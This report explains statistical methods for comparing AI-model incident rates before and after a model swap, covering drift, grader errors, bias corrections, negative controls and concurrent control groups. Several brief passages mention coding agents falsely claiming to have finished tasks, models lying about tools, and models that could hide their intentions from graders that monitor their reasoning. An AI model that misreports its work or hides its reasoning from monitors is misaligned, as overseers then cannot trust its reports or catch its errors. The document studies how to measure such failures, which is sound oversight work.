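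Matching on first messages does not remove the effect of users adapting to the new model. The first message comes before the model writes anything in that conversation, but the user may already have had twenty conversations with the new model. A user's first conversation after the swap is free of this influence, apart from any effect of launch publicity. Comparing it with the same user's later conversations gives a rough measure of adaptation, which also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those weeks.

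Most users may adapt only slightly. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users for six months and found that their messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. But a small minority of users could double the rate of rare incidents without noticeably changing these averages.

### Drift while the model stays the same

The weekly record described earlier is the most direct evidence of the combined size of these changes. Williams and colleagues found that the median category varied more within one deployment than between adjacent ones. They excluded weeks with unusually few conversations. They also excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment, so the results cover only two model swaps, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

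The order reversed above the 75th percentile, so a before-and-after difference of ordinary size is weak evidence about the model, and a very large jump is better evidence.

The researchers concede that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound this analysis. The choice of remedy depends on how much of the variation these changes caused. Reweighting old conversations can correct for a change in topics but not for a new system prompt, which a developer can address by replaying conversations with the same system prompt throughout. A developer that logs the date of every update can also measure how much the rate varies within the periods between updates, which gives a cleaner estimate of drift in the traffic.

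Chance also adds to the variation. If the sample of about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations was spread evenly over its 97 days, each week contained about 14,000. A category with 30 incidents per 100,000 turns would produce about four incidents a week, and counting two in one week and six in the next would not be unusual.

Once the analyst has subtracted chance variation, the remaining drift can go into the confidence interval. Let τ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of a period's incident rate around the model's long-run level. If drift in the two periods is independent, the approximate 95% interval for the ratio of new to old rates becomes

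ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1 ÷ old incidents + 1 ÷ new incidents + 2τ²))

A τ of 0.2 means the rate in a given period is typically about 20% above or below its long-run level. With this illustrative value, the interval for the rise in hate between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 widens from 1.55–3.1 to 1.1–4.2. The interval for violent wrongdoing widens from 0.46–0.89 to 0.33–1.2, so drift and chance together could explain its apparent fall.

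Grading more conversations does not shrink the drift term. If τ is 0.2, drift could still explain any increase by a factor of less than about 1.7, even with unlimited data. Averaging over a longer period reduces τ if the weekly fluctuations are unrelated to each other, but it does not help against a steady trend.

### How much history to use

A longer historical window contains more incidents and covers more of the calendar, but it resembles current traffic less closely than a recent one. Suppose a developer finds about 10 incidents a week in its graded sample and wants to know the old model's rate on the day of the swap. Changes in traffic have been raising the rate by 2% a week. The table shows the typical error for different windows. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

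| Window before the swap | Incidents | Chance error | Error from drift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 32% | 1% | 32% |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| 12 weeks | 120 | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| 26 weeks | 260 | 6% | 22% | 23% |

The 12-week window is slightly better than the 4-week one here, and a six-month window is worse than both. The best window gets shorter as drift speeds up and longer as incidents become rarer.

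Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from long time windows, hoping to cover more kinds of request and reduce seasonal effects. After seeing how much rates varied within deployments, they concluded that recent traffic might have been better. They did not test this by comparing forecasts made from recent traffic with forecasts made from long windows.

Models seldom stay in service for a year, which weakens the seasonal argument for a long window. GPT-5.1's sample covers 28 days in November and December, so it can't show how that model would have behaved in summer. A developer can still learn how requests change with the seasons from conversations with earlier models, since users' topics can be compared across models even when incident rates cannot. The developer can then reweight the old model's recent cases to match the expected mix of topics.

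A sensible default is to use the most recent weeks that contain enough incidents as the baseline, then repeat the analysis with a window twice as long. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the incident rate was already changing before the model swap, and neither window alone is a reliable baseline.

### Forecasts from old public conversations

A test with WildChat gives some idea of how much less accurate forecasts are when they use very old traffic. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts missed the models' production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production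 data.

In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate. This is better than guessing, but not accurate enough for a developer to rely on when deciding to roll back a model.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI's comparison of five models described earlier, also used public conversations from WildChat. Its largest errors were in six categories connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations it used had no more than two user messages, so the data contain few examples of the long, tool-based tasks that people now give to AI models. The average error of 2.44 therefore understates the error from using old traffic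 for the uses that have changed most.

WildChat differs from production traffic in more than its age. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains an unusually large share of experienced, heavy users, along with many automated requests that follow a template. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that 61.1% of WildChat's Australian conversations concerned work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures, although this gap mixes differences between countries with differences between data sets. A developer's own logs from two years ago might give better forecasts than WildChat.

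Newer public data are not necessarily better. In a later edition of WildChat, the number of templated requests rose so sharply that Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024.

### Interrupted time series

When the old model's rate was already rising or falling, an analyst can estimate the trend and compare the new model with its continuation. This design is called an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain how to use it when a policy reaches a whole population at once, as a model swap does. With the last term written relative to the date of the swap, the model is

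Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here Y is the incident rate in week T, T₀ is the time of the swap, and X is 0 before the swap and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the rate at the start of the record, and β₁ is the weekly change under the old model. β₂ is the level change, the jump in the rate at the swap. β₃ is the slope change, the difference between the weekly trends before and after the swap.

In the invented case, the rate averaged 19 in the old model's last month and 37 in the new model's first. Suppose the old model's rate rose steadily from 7 to 23 over its eight-week record. If that trend of 2 a week had continued, the average would have been 27 in the following month. The trend therefore accounts for 8 of the observed rise of 18, and the other 10 is the estimated effect of the swap. If the new model's rate began at 29 and rose by 4 a week, the level change is 6 and the slope change is 2 a week.

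Lopez Bernal and colleagues write the last term as β₃TX, with time counted from the start of the study. This gives the same fitted line but changes the meaning of β₂. In the example, β₂ would be 6 − 2 × 8 = −10, and an analyst who read it as the jump at the swap would report a fall of 10 instead of a rise of 6. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* found this misreading in 15 published studies.

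The tutorial advises choosing the expected form of the effect in advance, since an analyst who picks it from the data is more likely to mistake chance for an effect. A model that replaces another overnight should produce a level change on the same requests. A slope change could come from users adapting to the model, a gradual rollout or unrelated drift that happened to speed up. In *Who's in Charge?*, flagged conversations rose over several months, which the researchers took as a sign that new Claude models could not be the whole explanation. The models could still have contributed to the gradual rise by changing who used Claude and how.

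The design needs a longer record than is available for most models. Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate it with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They use 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with at least 600 admissions in each month. Admissions were about 11% lower than expected from the earlier trend, and adjusting for the seasons hardly changed the result. GPT-5.1's four weeks would give only four weekly points for estimating a trend. Neighbouring weeks also tend to be similar, so these points would carry less information than four independent observations.

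An analyst cannot separate the effects of two changes that happen on the same day, however long the record is. Suppose the developer launches a browsing tool together with the new model, and the analyst adds a variable F for the tool with its own effect γ. F and X are both 0 in every week before the launch and 1 in every week after it, so the data determine only the sum β₂ + γ. A level change of 6 could mean that the model added 6 and the tool added nothing, or that the tool added 10 and the model removed 4. The same problem arises when a new filter or system prompt launches with the model.

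The developer can avoid this by launching the tool a few weeks before or after the model, so that the two jumps happen at different times. If both have already launched, the developer can examine accounts that received the new model without the tool, provided those accounts are otherwise similar. It can also temporarily bring back the old model while keeping the tool, which Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe as adding a phase in which the intervention is withdrawn. If the rate then drops by about 6, the new model probably caused the jump.

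## Changes in how incidents are detected and labelled

The recorded incident rate can also jump when neither the model nor its users have changed, because developers have replaced graders, revised content policies, hired different labellers or rebuilt the software that prepares logs.

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true incidents that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. With all rates written as fractions of turns,

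flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the real incidents the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. With a true rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.99%, the grader catches 9 of the 10 incidents and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 99,990 turns. The flagged rate is about 19 per 100,000, the same as the old model's in the invented case. If an update raises the grader's specificity to 99.995%, the false alarms drop to about 5 and the flagged rate to about 14. The dashboard then shows a fall of 26%, although the model behaves as before.

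When incidents are this rare, small changes in specificity affect the flagged rate much more than small changes in sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add only half a flag per 100,000 turns. But if specificity fell from 99.99% to 99.972%, the flagged rate would rise from 19 to 37 per 100,000 turns, which is the whole rise in the invented case.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

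true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the original grader, this gives (0.00019 − 0.0001) ÷ 0.8999 ≈ 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000. If the grader's error rates stay the same, a flagged rate of 37 per 100,000 corresponds to a true rate of 30. The true rate has then tripled, while the flagged rate has not quite doubled, because both flagged rates include 10 false alarms per 100,000. The increase is less distorted, at 18 per 100,000 instead of 20.

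The correction depends on accurate figures for sensitivity and specificity. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance arises because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people, too few to measure specificity well.

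Incident graders need far more validation data than this. If a grader raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless replies, the rule of three still allows up to 300 false alarms per 100,000. It is more practical to have people review the flags from production:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flags that reviewers confirm ÷ sensitivity

In the example, reviewers would confirm 9 of every 19 flags, which gives 19 × (9 ÷ 19) ÷ 0.9 = 10. Reviewing a few hundred flags is enough for a usable estimate of the share of flags that are confirmed. Sensitivity is still hard to measure because the missed incidents are scattered among a huge number of unflagged turns.

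Sensitivity and specificity figures from an old validation study may not fit the current grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the correction to language models that grade answers, and estimates both figures from a set of human-labelled cases. A developer would have to re-estimate them after each change of grader. Sometimes the corrected rate is impossible, which shows that a figure is outdated. For example, if the developer assumes a specificity of 99.98% when the flagged rate is 14 per 100,000, the corrected rate is about −7 per 100,000.

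### Changes to policies, instructions and pipelines

A grader's output depends on its instructions as well as its model. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI tested the monitor that rates its coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The researchers removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and had it rate cases of that kind again. Of the cases normally rated 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half still received a 3. Adding a description of a newly noticed kind of misbehaviour could therefore more than double the number of cases of that kind recorded as severe.

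Redrawing categories has a similar effect. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment because the two overlapped. If it also merged the production rates, GPT-5.4's 39.0 hateful and 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000 turns would combine into a rate between 63.4, if every hateful reply was also harassing, and 102.4, if none was. An analyst needs the labels of individual replies to work out the combined rate. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and data sets change, so readers should generally not compare the card's scores directly with those in earlier cards.

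According to the GPT-5.6 card, pipeline changes also prevented a fair check of OpenAI's April forecasts for GPT-5.5, because that model's production rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future cards.

The last step of the procedure that Williams and colleagues describe is to run the same measurements on real traffic after release. Without this step, nobody outside the company can tell whether the GPT-5.5 forecasts were accurate. To make sure it can repeat the measurements, a developer can keep the old graders and processing software working until it has scored the forecast, even if it already uses better ones for new work.

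### Regrading old conversations

The usual remedy for a changed grader is to run the current one on the old model's stored conversations. Williams and colleagues, for example, used recomputed results for GPT-5 on difficult prompts because the graders had changed since OpenAI published that model's system card. If regrading everything costs too much, the developer can run both graders on a random sample of old conversations to estimate how much the change of grader alone affects the rate.

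Regrading an old model under a revised policy may count behaviour as a violation even though it followed the rules at the time. This is appropriate when deciding whether to bring the model back, since it would have to meet today's policy, but it would be an unfair way to judge how well the developer enforced its earlier policy.

Even partial deletion of the old conversations can bias the result. Some developers may keep flagged conversations for investigation and delete the rest. The new grader can then remove some of the old flags, but it can't find incidents the old grader missed. Regrading can therefore only lower the old model's measured incident rate, which makes the new model look worse by comparison.

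The stored records may also lack information that the grader needs. Williams and colleagues detected misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, with graders that read the model's full reasoning as well as its reply. In their test with public WildChat conversations, forecasts for these categories differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.5 when the graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), and the researchers expect the reasoning to matter more for some categories than for others.

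The grader's sensitivity may change even when the records are complete. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. The grader would then catch fewer deceptive replies, and the new model would appear more honest than it is.

### Graders that err more on one model

A single grader can have different error rates on different models. Suppose two models each have a true incident rate of 10 per 100,000, and the grader catches 9 of those 10 for both. If it also raises 10 false alarms per 100,000 on the old model and 20 on the new one, the flagged rates are 19 and 29. Regrading both models with the same grader would reproduce this false increase.

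OpenAI found a grading error of this kind in its tests for GPT-5.5. On difficult prompts about hate, the failure rate appeared to rise from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the higher rate to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

The increase in fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 replay may be another such error, since OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details affected the two models differently. OpenAI does not explain how in the card, but a model may guess at a detail that the software removed, and the grader may then flag the guess as fabricated. A model that guesses more often would get more false alarms. OpenAI planned to investigate further, and until someone checks a sample of the flags for each model, the apparent increase is weak evidence that fabrication really increased.

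Correcting for grader error can make this problem worse if the analyst uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows the differences estimated with two language models as judges, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means Gemma 3 did better.

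| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models turned a modest error in the estimated difference into a large one, and the true difference lay well outside the interval. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge's labels to refine the estimate, got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size.

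Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model. A large difference in J between two models is a warning against sharing error rates between them, but sharing can also be unsafe when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not significant, yet the shared correction still made Gemma 3 appear clearly less accurate.

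These were exam questions that the models often got wrong, so the exact figures do not apply to rare incidents. PPI++ would also work poorly for rare incidents, because a human-labelled random sample of ordinary size would contain hardly any. When one model replaces another, the most useful check is probably to have people review flagged replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

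### When the labellers change

Human labellers make different errors from one another, so a measured rate can change when the staff changes. In *HERO*, Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of 3D objects produced by two versions of a generative model. Across seven labellers, agreement with an expert ranged from less than 40% to more than 80%. Two of the people who rated the older version's objects did not rate the newer version's, and the others' shares of the work changed between versions. A simple comparison of the ratings would therefore mix the effect of the model change with the effect of the staff change.

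Their method, HERO, uses past expert labels to correct for this. It requires that experts have labelled a random subset of the old cases, and it works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's sensitivity and specificity from the old cases that have expert labels.
2. Use these figures to estimate how likely each remaining old case is to be defective, then re-estimate the labellers' reliability from all the old cases. Repeat until the figures settle.
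3. In the new round, which has no expert labels, find the defect rate that makes the labellers' answers most probable, given their reliability.
4. Adjust the result for chance differences between the new prompts and the much larger set of old ones.

The third step gives reliable labellers more influence. If a labeller who is right 90% of the time reports a defect and two who are right 60% of the time report none, a majority vote counts the object as sound. But these answers are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 4 times as likely if the object is defective as if it is sound.

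The fourth step reduces variance. If the new sample happens to include more prompts that tend to produce defects, HERO lowers its estimate to compensate.

In the test on defects, the true rate was about 24%. Majority voting gave 11.0%, an error of 13.0 percentage points. HERO gave 30.2% after the third step and 28.8% after the fourth, an error of 4.8 points. HERO's estimates varied more from sample to sample than majority voting's, but its overall error (which combines bias and variance) was about 39% smaller. The final adjustment reduced the standard deviation by roughly 5% to 10% in this test and in a second test on safety ratings.

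HERO assumes that each labeller is as reliable in the new round as in the old one. A revised policy or a new model whose defects are harder to spot would break this assumption. HERO also requires every labeller in the new round to have worked on the old data, so it cannot calibrate a newly hired labeller or a new automated grader.

The final adjustment also assumes that the prompts come from the same mix in both rounds. If users have changed what they ask, the adjustment would pull the estimate towards the old mix. In the defect test, Ruan and colleagues adjusted for GPT-5's ratings of the objects instead of features of the prompts. This is riskier, because a real improvement in the new model would also change those ratings, and the adjustment could hide part of that improvement.

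The theory behind HERO also requires a defect rate that is not close to zero, so the method is better suited to difficult prompts or to replies that a grader has already flagged than to random samples of traffic.

### Press attention and public incident databases

Outsiders without access to logs often rely on databases of incidents reported in the news. These databases have low sensitivity, which changes with how much attention journalists pay to a subject. If the press covers 5% of incidents one year and 10% the next, the count doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same.

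*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well press reports track a more complete record. It compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports.

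The researchers used the same rules to sort each month in both records into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phases matched in 15.3% of the 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The agreement score (kappa) was 0.062, barely above the 0 expected by chance. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation.

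The two records disagree partly because the database contains so few incidents. More than half of the months had no incidents in the database, so the rules assigned those months to a "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which never appeared in the state's record. The state's collision counts are also not adjusted for the amount of testing, so they rise when companies test more cars.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from the database by reading the individual reports. They used the reports to identify events such as the arrival of the company Cruise on California's roads in 2022 and its withdrawal after a crash in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this is weak evidence that a panel could recognize such turning points as they happen. A count of press reports is even less suitable for comparing two versions of an AI model, because a launch increases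 press coverage as well as use.

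## Checking a historical comparison with negative controls and a concurrent group

Reweighting old cases and regrading old conversations remove only the differences that analysts have noticed. To look for unnoticed differences, an analyst can run the same comparison on an outcome that the model swap could not have affected, which epidemiologists call a negative control. If that outcome also jumps when the new model is introduced, something besides the model changed, and it may have distorted the incident rate too.

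*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control that detects bias. The treatment must not affect the control, and the control must have the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest. In a study of whether a vaccine causes seizures, a bruised toe meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. People who often see doctors are more likely to have either problem on record. However, a winter virus could cause seizures but not bruised toes.

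Researchers seldom justify the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control would be expected to share the bias.

A change in a negative control is stronger evidence of bias than no change is of its absence. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that two opposing biases can cancel out, and that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the outcome of interest. The control outcome may also be too rare to show a change.

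### Historical comparisons in vaccine safety

Researchers have tested historical comparison at scale in vaccine monitoring, where they compare diagnoses after vaccination with a background rate from earlier records. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 recent studies that monitored vaccines in near real time. Fourteen used historical rates and eight used a concurrent group, including some that used both.

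Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, measured how often historical comparisons give wrong results. They used four large US databases of health records and insurance claims, and vaccines against H1N1 influenza, seasonal influenza, shingles and human papillomavirus (HPV). The background rates came from the same months one year earlier. Clinical experts helped choose 93 outcomes that the vaccines do not cause, so the true rate ratio for each was 1. The researchers also simulated harms by adding cases after vaccination until the true ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4.

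The unadjusted comparisons missed at most 10% of the simulated harms (type 2 errors). But they raised false alarms on 30% to 100% of the negative controls, when a test at the 5% significance level should do so on about 5%. A method that flags nearly everything will rarely miss a real harm, so the low type 2 error rate is little evidence that the method works. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true ratio at most 51% of the time, and in one analysis they never did.

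Adjustment helped only partly. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, 12 of 13 analyses still flagged at least 40% of the negative controls. They also tried measuring the background rate in the weeks after a random doctor's visit, since vaccinated people have just seen a health worker. This lowered the type 1 error for the H1N1 vaccine from 100% to 50% in one database but raised it from 50% to 80% in another. Combining both adjustments worked better. For the HPV vaccine, it reduced the type 1 error from 70% to 30% in one database. Across all versions, type 1 error ranged from 20% to 100% and type 2 error from 0% to 20%. The true error may be higher, because Li and colleagues left out negative controls whose rate in the whole population had changed by more than half.

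### Comparison with self-controlled designs

Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, tested historical comparison and other designs on the same databases. One of their examples is bruised toes after H1N1 vaccination. Based on the previous year's rate, they expected 3.4 cases in the four weeks after vaccination but found 14, a ratio of 4.08 (95% interval 2.30 to 6.62). With a self-controlled case series, which compares the weeks after vaccination with other weeks in the same person's record, the ratio was 1.07 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.81).

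More widely, historical comparisons and case-control studies tended to exaggerate risk, while self-controlled designs had much less bias. Schuemie and colleagues suspect that vaccinated people were more vulnerable to illness of every kind, a difference that matters less when a study compares each person with themselves.

Those error rates should not be applied directly to AI models. A developer that moves every user to a new model avoids the bias of comparing people who chose a vaccine with the general population, but loses the main advantage of the self-controlled design. People get vaccinated on different days, so the analyst can separate the vaccine's effect from the season's. If every user changes model overnight, comparing each user's conversations before and after the change controls for who the users are but not for anything else that changed that week.

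### Empirical calibration

With enough negative controls, an analyst can estimate how large the error in a comparison tends to be and allow for it in the test. This is empirical calibration, which Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain as follows:

1. Choose a large set of negative controls, typically 50 to 100, and estimate the rate ratio for each with the same design as the main comparison.
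2. Take the logarithm of each ratio. With no bias, these would scatter around zero by no more than chance allows.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the scatter that chance does not explain. Its mean μ is the typical bias and its standard deviation σ is how much the bias varies between outcomes.
4. Test the outcome of interest against this distribution instead of against zero.

If s is the ordinary standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, the calibrated test statistic is

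z = (log of the estimated ratio − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

Suppose the safety team in the invented case grades 200,000 turns from each period and finds 38 incidents with the old model and 74 with the new one. The ratio is 1.95, its logarithm is 0.67 and s is 0.20. Without calibration, z is 3.3 and the one-sided p-value is 0.0004. Now suppose that the negative controls rose by a factor of 1.2 on average, which makes μ 0.18, and that σ is 0.25. The calibrated z is 1.5 and the p-value is 0.07, so the increase is no longer significant at the 5% level.

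Like the drift term τ in the earlier confidence interval, σ does not shrink as the sample grows. Even with unlimited data, the observed ratio would have to exceed about 1.8 to be statistically significant in the calibrated test. Li and colleagues found in practice that calibration brought type 1 error down to about the intended level but increased type 2 error.

Calibration also changes how the designs rank. In the 2022 comparison, the historical design was the quickest after calibration to detect simulated harms with a true ratio of 4, because it uses the data efficiently. Only designs that had little bias before calibration, such as the self-controlled case series, could detect smaller effects.

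The method assumes that the bias in the outcome of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases in the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming no bias. They advise against asking experts to guess the distribution, because people tend to underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed. Bots and colleagues caution that if the negative controls do not represent the relevant biases, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones.

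### Testing every week

A safety team will test repeatedly as data arrive rather than wait months for a single test. If it runs an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests set a stricter threshold to keep that overall chance at 5%.

Early vaccine monitoring used a sequential test that required researchers to specify the size of the increase they were looking for. Davis (2013) explains in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that this failed because the result depended on the size they chose. If the true ratio is 1.2, a test for a ratio of 1.2 favours an increase, but a test for a ratio of 2 favours no increase. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which estimates the size of the increase from the data.

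For a historical comparison, let O be the number of incidents so far and E the number expected from the old rate. Whenever O exceeds E, the test statistic is

log likelihood ratio = O × log(O ÷ E) − (O − E)

To find the threshold, the analyst simulates many monitoring periods in which nothing has changed, records the statistic's highest value in each, and picks the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed.

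For the bruised toes, O is 14 and E is 3.43 before rounding, so the statistic is 9.1, far above the threshold of 1.73. The test correctly showed that chance does not explain the excess, but the vaccine did not cause it either. MaxSPRT accounts for repeated looks at the data but does not correct a biased baseline.

Schuemie and colleagues therefore combine the two corrections. In each simulation, they draw a random bias from the distribution fitted to the negative controls and multiply the expected count by it, which usually raises the threshold. The table shows the share of negative controls that each method wrongly flagged over nine monthly checks of the H1N1 vaccine. The historical comparison already adjusted for age, sex and doctor's visits.

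| Corrections | Historical comparison | Self-controlled case series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

For the historical comparison, calibration did more than MaxSPRT, but only the combination brought false alarms close to 5%.

A developer who checks incident rates weekly would face two further problems. The usual version of MaxSPRT for historical comparisons treats the old rate as known exactly, which is a poor assumption if the old record contains only ten incidents. Also, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, most sequential methods assume that data from earlier tests do not change later. Incident counts will often change as reviewers overturn flags and late complaints arrive. Vaccine researchers have handled similar reporting delays by waiting until the records are nearly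 complete. In some of the studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, they waited 12 weeks. A developer could wait a week or two for human review of each week's incidents, then freeze the labels for the test.

### Possible negative controls for a model release

The vaccine studies suggest, by analogy, several negative controls for AI models. A developer would need to test these controls on its own data.

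The first negative control is the rate of disallowed requests in users' opening messages, since the model has not yet written anything in the conversation. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the public collection of conversations used earlier, did a rough version of this check by measuring toxicity by month in both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. In April and May 2023 the replies were toxic more often than the messages, but over the whole collection they were toxic less often (6.58% against 10.46%). The paper attributes the change mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. The data on users' messages make this explanation more plausible, because a shift in users' requests should have changed the toxicity of their messages too. Opening messages alone would be a cleaner control, because the model's replies can influence later messages.

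Suppose disallowed requests rise from 2.0% to 2.6% of opening messages after a swap. If the old model's incident rate would have risen by the same proportion, from 19 to 24.7 per 100,000, the ratio of the new model's rate to the old model's falls from 1.95 to 1.5. But Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that the bias in the outcome of interest may differ in size, or even direction, from the bias in a negative control. It is therefore safer to treat the rise in disallowed requests as a sign of a problem with the comparison than to use it to adjust the ratio.

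This control would mislead in several situations:

- Users discover that the new model refuses less and send it more disallowed requests. The release then caused the shift, and adjusting for it would hide part of the harm.
- The share of disallowed requests stays the same, but the requests become harder to recognize. The control stays flat while the comparison is biased.
- The incidents have little to do with disallowed requests, as when a coding agent falsely claims to have finished a task.

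The second possible control is the incident rate in another of the company's products whose model did not change. If that rate jumps in the week of the release, the cause may be a new grader, a news event or the end of a school term. The release itself could also cause the jump if users move between the products. If the riskiest users instead leave the unchanged product to try the new model, the unchanged product's rate falls while the new model's rises. A flat rate is weak reassurance because launch publicity may never have reached the unchanged product's users.

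Neither control supplies the 50 or more estimates that calibration needs. A developer could get more estimates from placebo swaps, by pretending that a swap took place in the middle of one model's deployment and comparing the weeks before and after. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes placebo tests, used mostly in economics and political science, as checks for an association that should be absent if a design's assumptions hold. Twenty incident categories and three placebo dates would give 60 ratios whose true value is 1, provided that the developer avoids dates when it changed the system prompt or filters. Ratios from the same week would be correlated, so the 60 would carry less information than 60 separate negative controls. They would also measure only ordinary drift and miss the effects of the publicity and new users that a real launch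 brings.

### Keeping some users on the old model

A concurrent control group avoids most of these problems. The developer randomly chooses a small share of users, perhaps 1% to 5%, and leaves them on the old model for a few weeks. The same news, holidays and grader changes affect both groups, and the developer can apply the same filters to both.

The concurrent group needs to be chosen at random. In Schuemie and colleagues' 2022 study, concurrent comparisons between vaccinated and unvaccinated people were biased upwards or downwards depending on how the researchers picked the dates to compare. The bias remained even when they matched people on propensity scores built from all the recorded drugs, diagnoses and procedures. Customers who choose to stay on an older model through an API are also a poor control group, since they may have built their products around it or have unusually cautious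 engineers.

The developer should compare users by the group it assigned them to, even if some of them used the other model. The resulting difference is a service-level effect, because it includes any change in what people ask as they get used to the new model.

A staged rollout gives the new model to a small share of users first, then to more. If the order is random, users who are still waiting serve as the control group. Because people switch on different dates, the developer can also compare each user before and after the switch, as in the self-controlled vaccine studies.

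If volunteers or paying customers get a model first, the early results may not hold for everyone. Gandhi and colleagues note that the first people to get a vaccine tend to be at higher risk. Early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix showed a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase did not persist as monitoring continued.

Staged access can reveal new kinds of failure even without a control group. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored limited access. To detect smaller changes, a developer needs to measure failure rates. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure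 Copilot, explains that a new model makes some responses better and others worse, so engineers have to measure the overall effect before deciding whether to roll it back.

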